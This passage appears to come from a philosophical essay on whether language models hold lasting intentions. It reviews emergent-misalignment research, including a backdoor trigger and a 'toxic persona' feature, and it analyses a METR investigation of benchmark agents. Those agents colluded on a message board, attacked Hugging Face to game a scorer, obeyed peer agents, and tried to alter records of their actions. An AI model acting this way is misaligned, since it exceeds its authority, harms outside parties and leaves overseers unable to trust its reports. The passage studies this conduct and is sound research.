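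Goldstein and Levinstein give some reasons to take this possibility seriously for models. Coding agents can break a large objective into smaller ones, follow a plan over many steps and change it when something fails, which looks much like acting on an intention. But their objectives come from the user's prompt, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who argues that current alignment training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt. If he is right, an agent's behaviour comes from a mixture of pretraining, further training and instructions, with no overall ranking of goals.

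A model could still have a general intention despite these points. People also pursue goals that others have set for them, and someone with amnesia can have a lasting aim without remembering when they adopted it. A model's weights stay the same between conversations, so a disposition stored there could produce the same intention each time. But these points do undermine the assumption that an intention found in one session will probably be there in the next.

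Research on *emergent misalignment* is some of the best evidence that a model can have dispositions that reach across tasks. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The examples covered nothing else, yet the model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. For instance, it said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

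The broad change depended on the apparent purpose of the code. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the assistant's code was the same. The model therefore seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly write insecure code, and not just a habit of writing it.

Later studies found internal states that control much of this effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, compared activations before and after such training and identified a "toxic persona" feature, also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it improved an affected model's behaviour. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, extracted a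 direction from one altered Qwen model and used it to reduce misbehaviour in versions trained on different datasets.

This is a serious objection to the view that models have only local states. A single direction can affect answers about many subjects, and an intervention based on one kind of training can work after a different kind. Researchers have roughly the kind of evidence for a broad disposition that the fourth and fifth premises require.

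A disposition to answer like a villain is not an intention, because it doesn't specify an outcome that the model is trying to bring about. These experiments also didn't test whether the model would try another way if its first attempt failed, and the disposition didn't affect most of the answers to the selected questions. Betley and colleagues also showed that a disposition can affect answers on many subjects and still depend on a narrow cue. When they trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger phrase, it gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise.

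A model may carry a role, rather than a single aim, from one setting to another. If it has learned to play a character who resents people, the character could form a different aim in each conversation, such as insulting a user in one and giving dangerous advice in another. An overseer who found the persona feature could predict that the model would behave badly across many settings, but not what it would be trying to achieve. Such a prediction would be valuable for safety, and it's easier to establish than a general intention.

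### The motives behind the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. Many of the agents went beyond their assigned tasks, and hundreds took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attempts to explain why. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

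The investigators had two main sources, both text. One was more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board used by about 1,200 agents. The other was about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited chains of thought. METR concludes that the roughly 700 attackers seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal answers.

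The agents' behaviour supports this quite well. To pass a task, an agent had to retrieve data proving that it had broken into a system. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the required data without completing the tasks. They already had the answers, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had got them, so they looked for a way to make their success look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so they could have submitted the answers and passed.

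The agents' mistake helps identify their motive. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had no reason to continue. Their actions make sense if they wanted to pass the test and believed that the answers weren't enough. Their written reasoning and messages describe the same aim, and other agents acted on the messages.

There is also less reason to distrust the text than a public statement. Agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, which they had reason to leave out if they were trying to look good. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, but they didn't seem interested in changing their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why. Training may have made the agents unconcerned about scorers reading their reasoning, or they may have picked up the idea from the paper describing the benchmark.

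METR's explanation has several levels, and the evidence is weaker at the higher ones. The agents attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer so that they could pass impossible tasks. It is less clear why they put passing, or helping others pass, above staying within their instructions. METR reports that agents joined because they thought the research would be broadly useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". They may also have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher said the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases.

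These motives would lead to different behaviour if the circumstances changed:

| Main motive | The agent has already passed its own task | Another agent assigns it work that helps nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Passing its own task | Loses interest | Ignores the assignment |
| Helping its peers | Continues | Ignores the assignment |
| Following other agents' instructions | Continues if told to | Does the work |

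The incident offers some evidence on the first two. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents information. They seem to have been willing to help even when it hurt their own results. But in many cases the recruiters had chosen agents that were running out of budget, and at least one recruiter told an agent that it had no chance of scoring anyway. By their own standards, these agents may have given up little by helping, so their choices don't show how they would have chosen if they had more to lose.

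It's also hard to say how common any of these motives were. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's transcripts came almost entirely from agents that had used the message board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, but we can't infer from this how an average agent would have behaved. A few agents held back. One, quoted in the LessWrong discussion under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, recognised the activity as malicious and decided to avoid it.

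The analysis may be biased. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-looking description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no sign that Sol was lying, but they couldn't rule it out. A commenter on LessWrong asked whether they could have used open-weight models, whose activations outsiders can inspect.

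Even so, reading the agents' reasoning was far better than guessing from the outcome. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they at first had a "fundamentally incorrect" idea of what had happened. Someone who knew only that agents had attacked a company holding relevant data might easily have concluded that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

METR's explanation is therefore a well-supported account of what many agents were trying to do during one week. It isn't a finding about a general intention, and METR doesn't present it as one. The agreed scope left out whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern (close to the fourth premise), how it had arisen in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances (close to the fifth).

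Researchers would need new experiments to answer these questions. They could, for example, tell agents truthfully that the scorer doesn't check their methods, or give them tasks they can complete, and see whether the agents still break the rules. METR couldn't run such tests on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol is publicly available, so outsiders can still test its behaviour, but they would need OpenAI's cooperation to find out whether the same internal state produces that behaviour each time.
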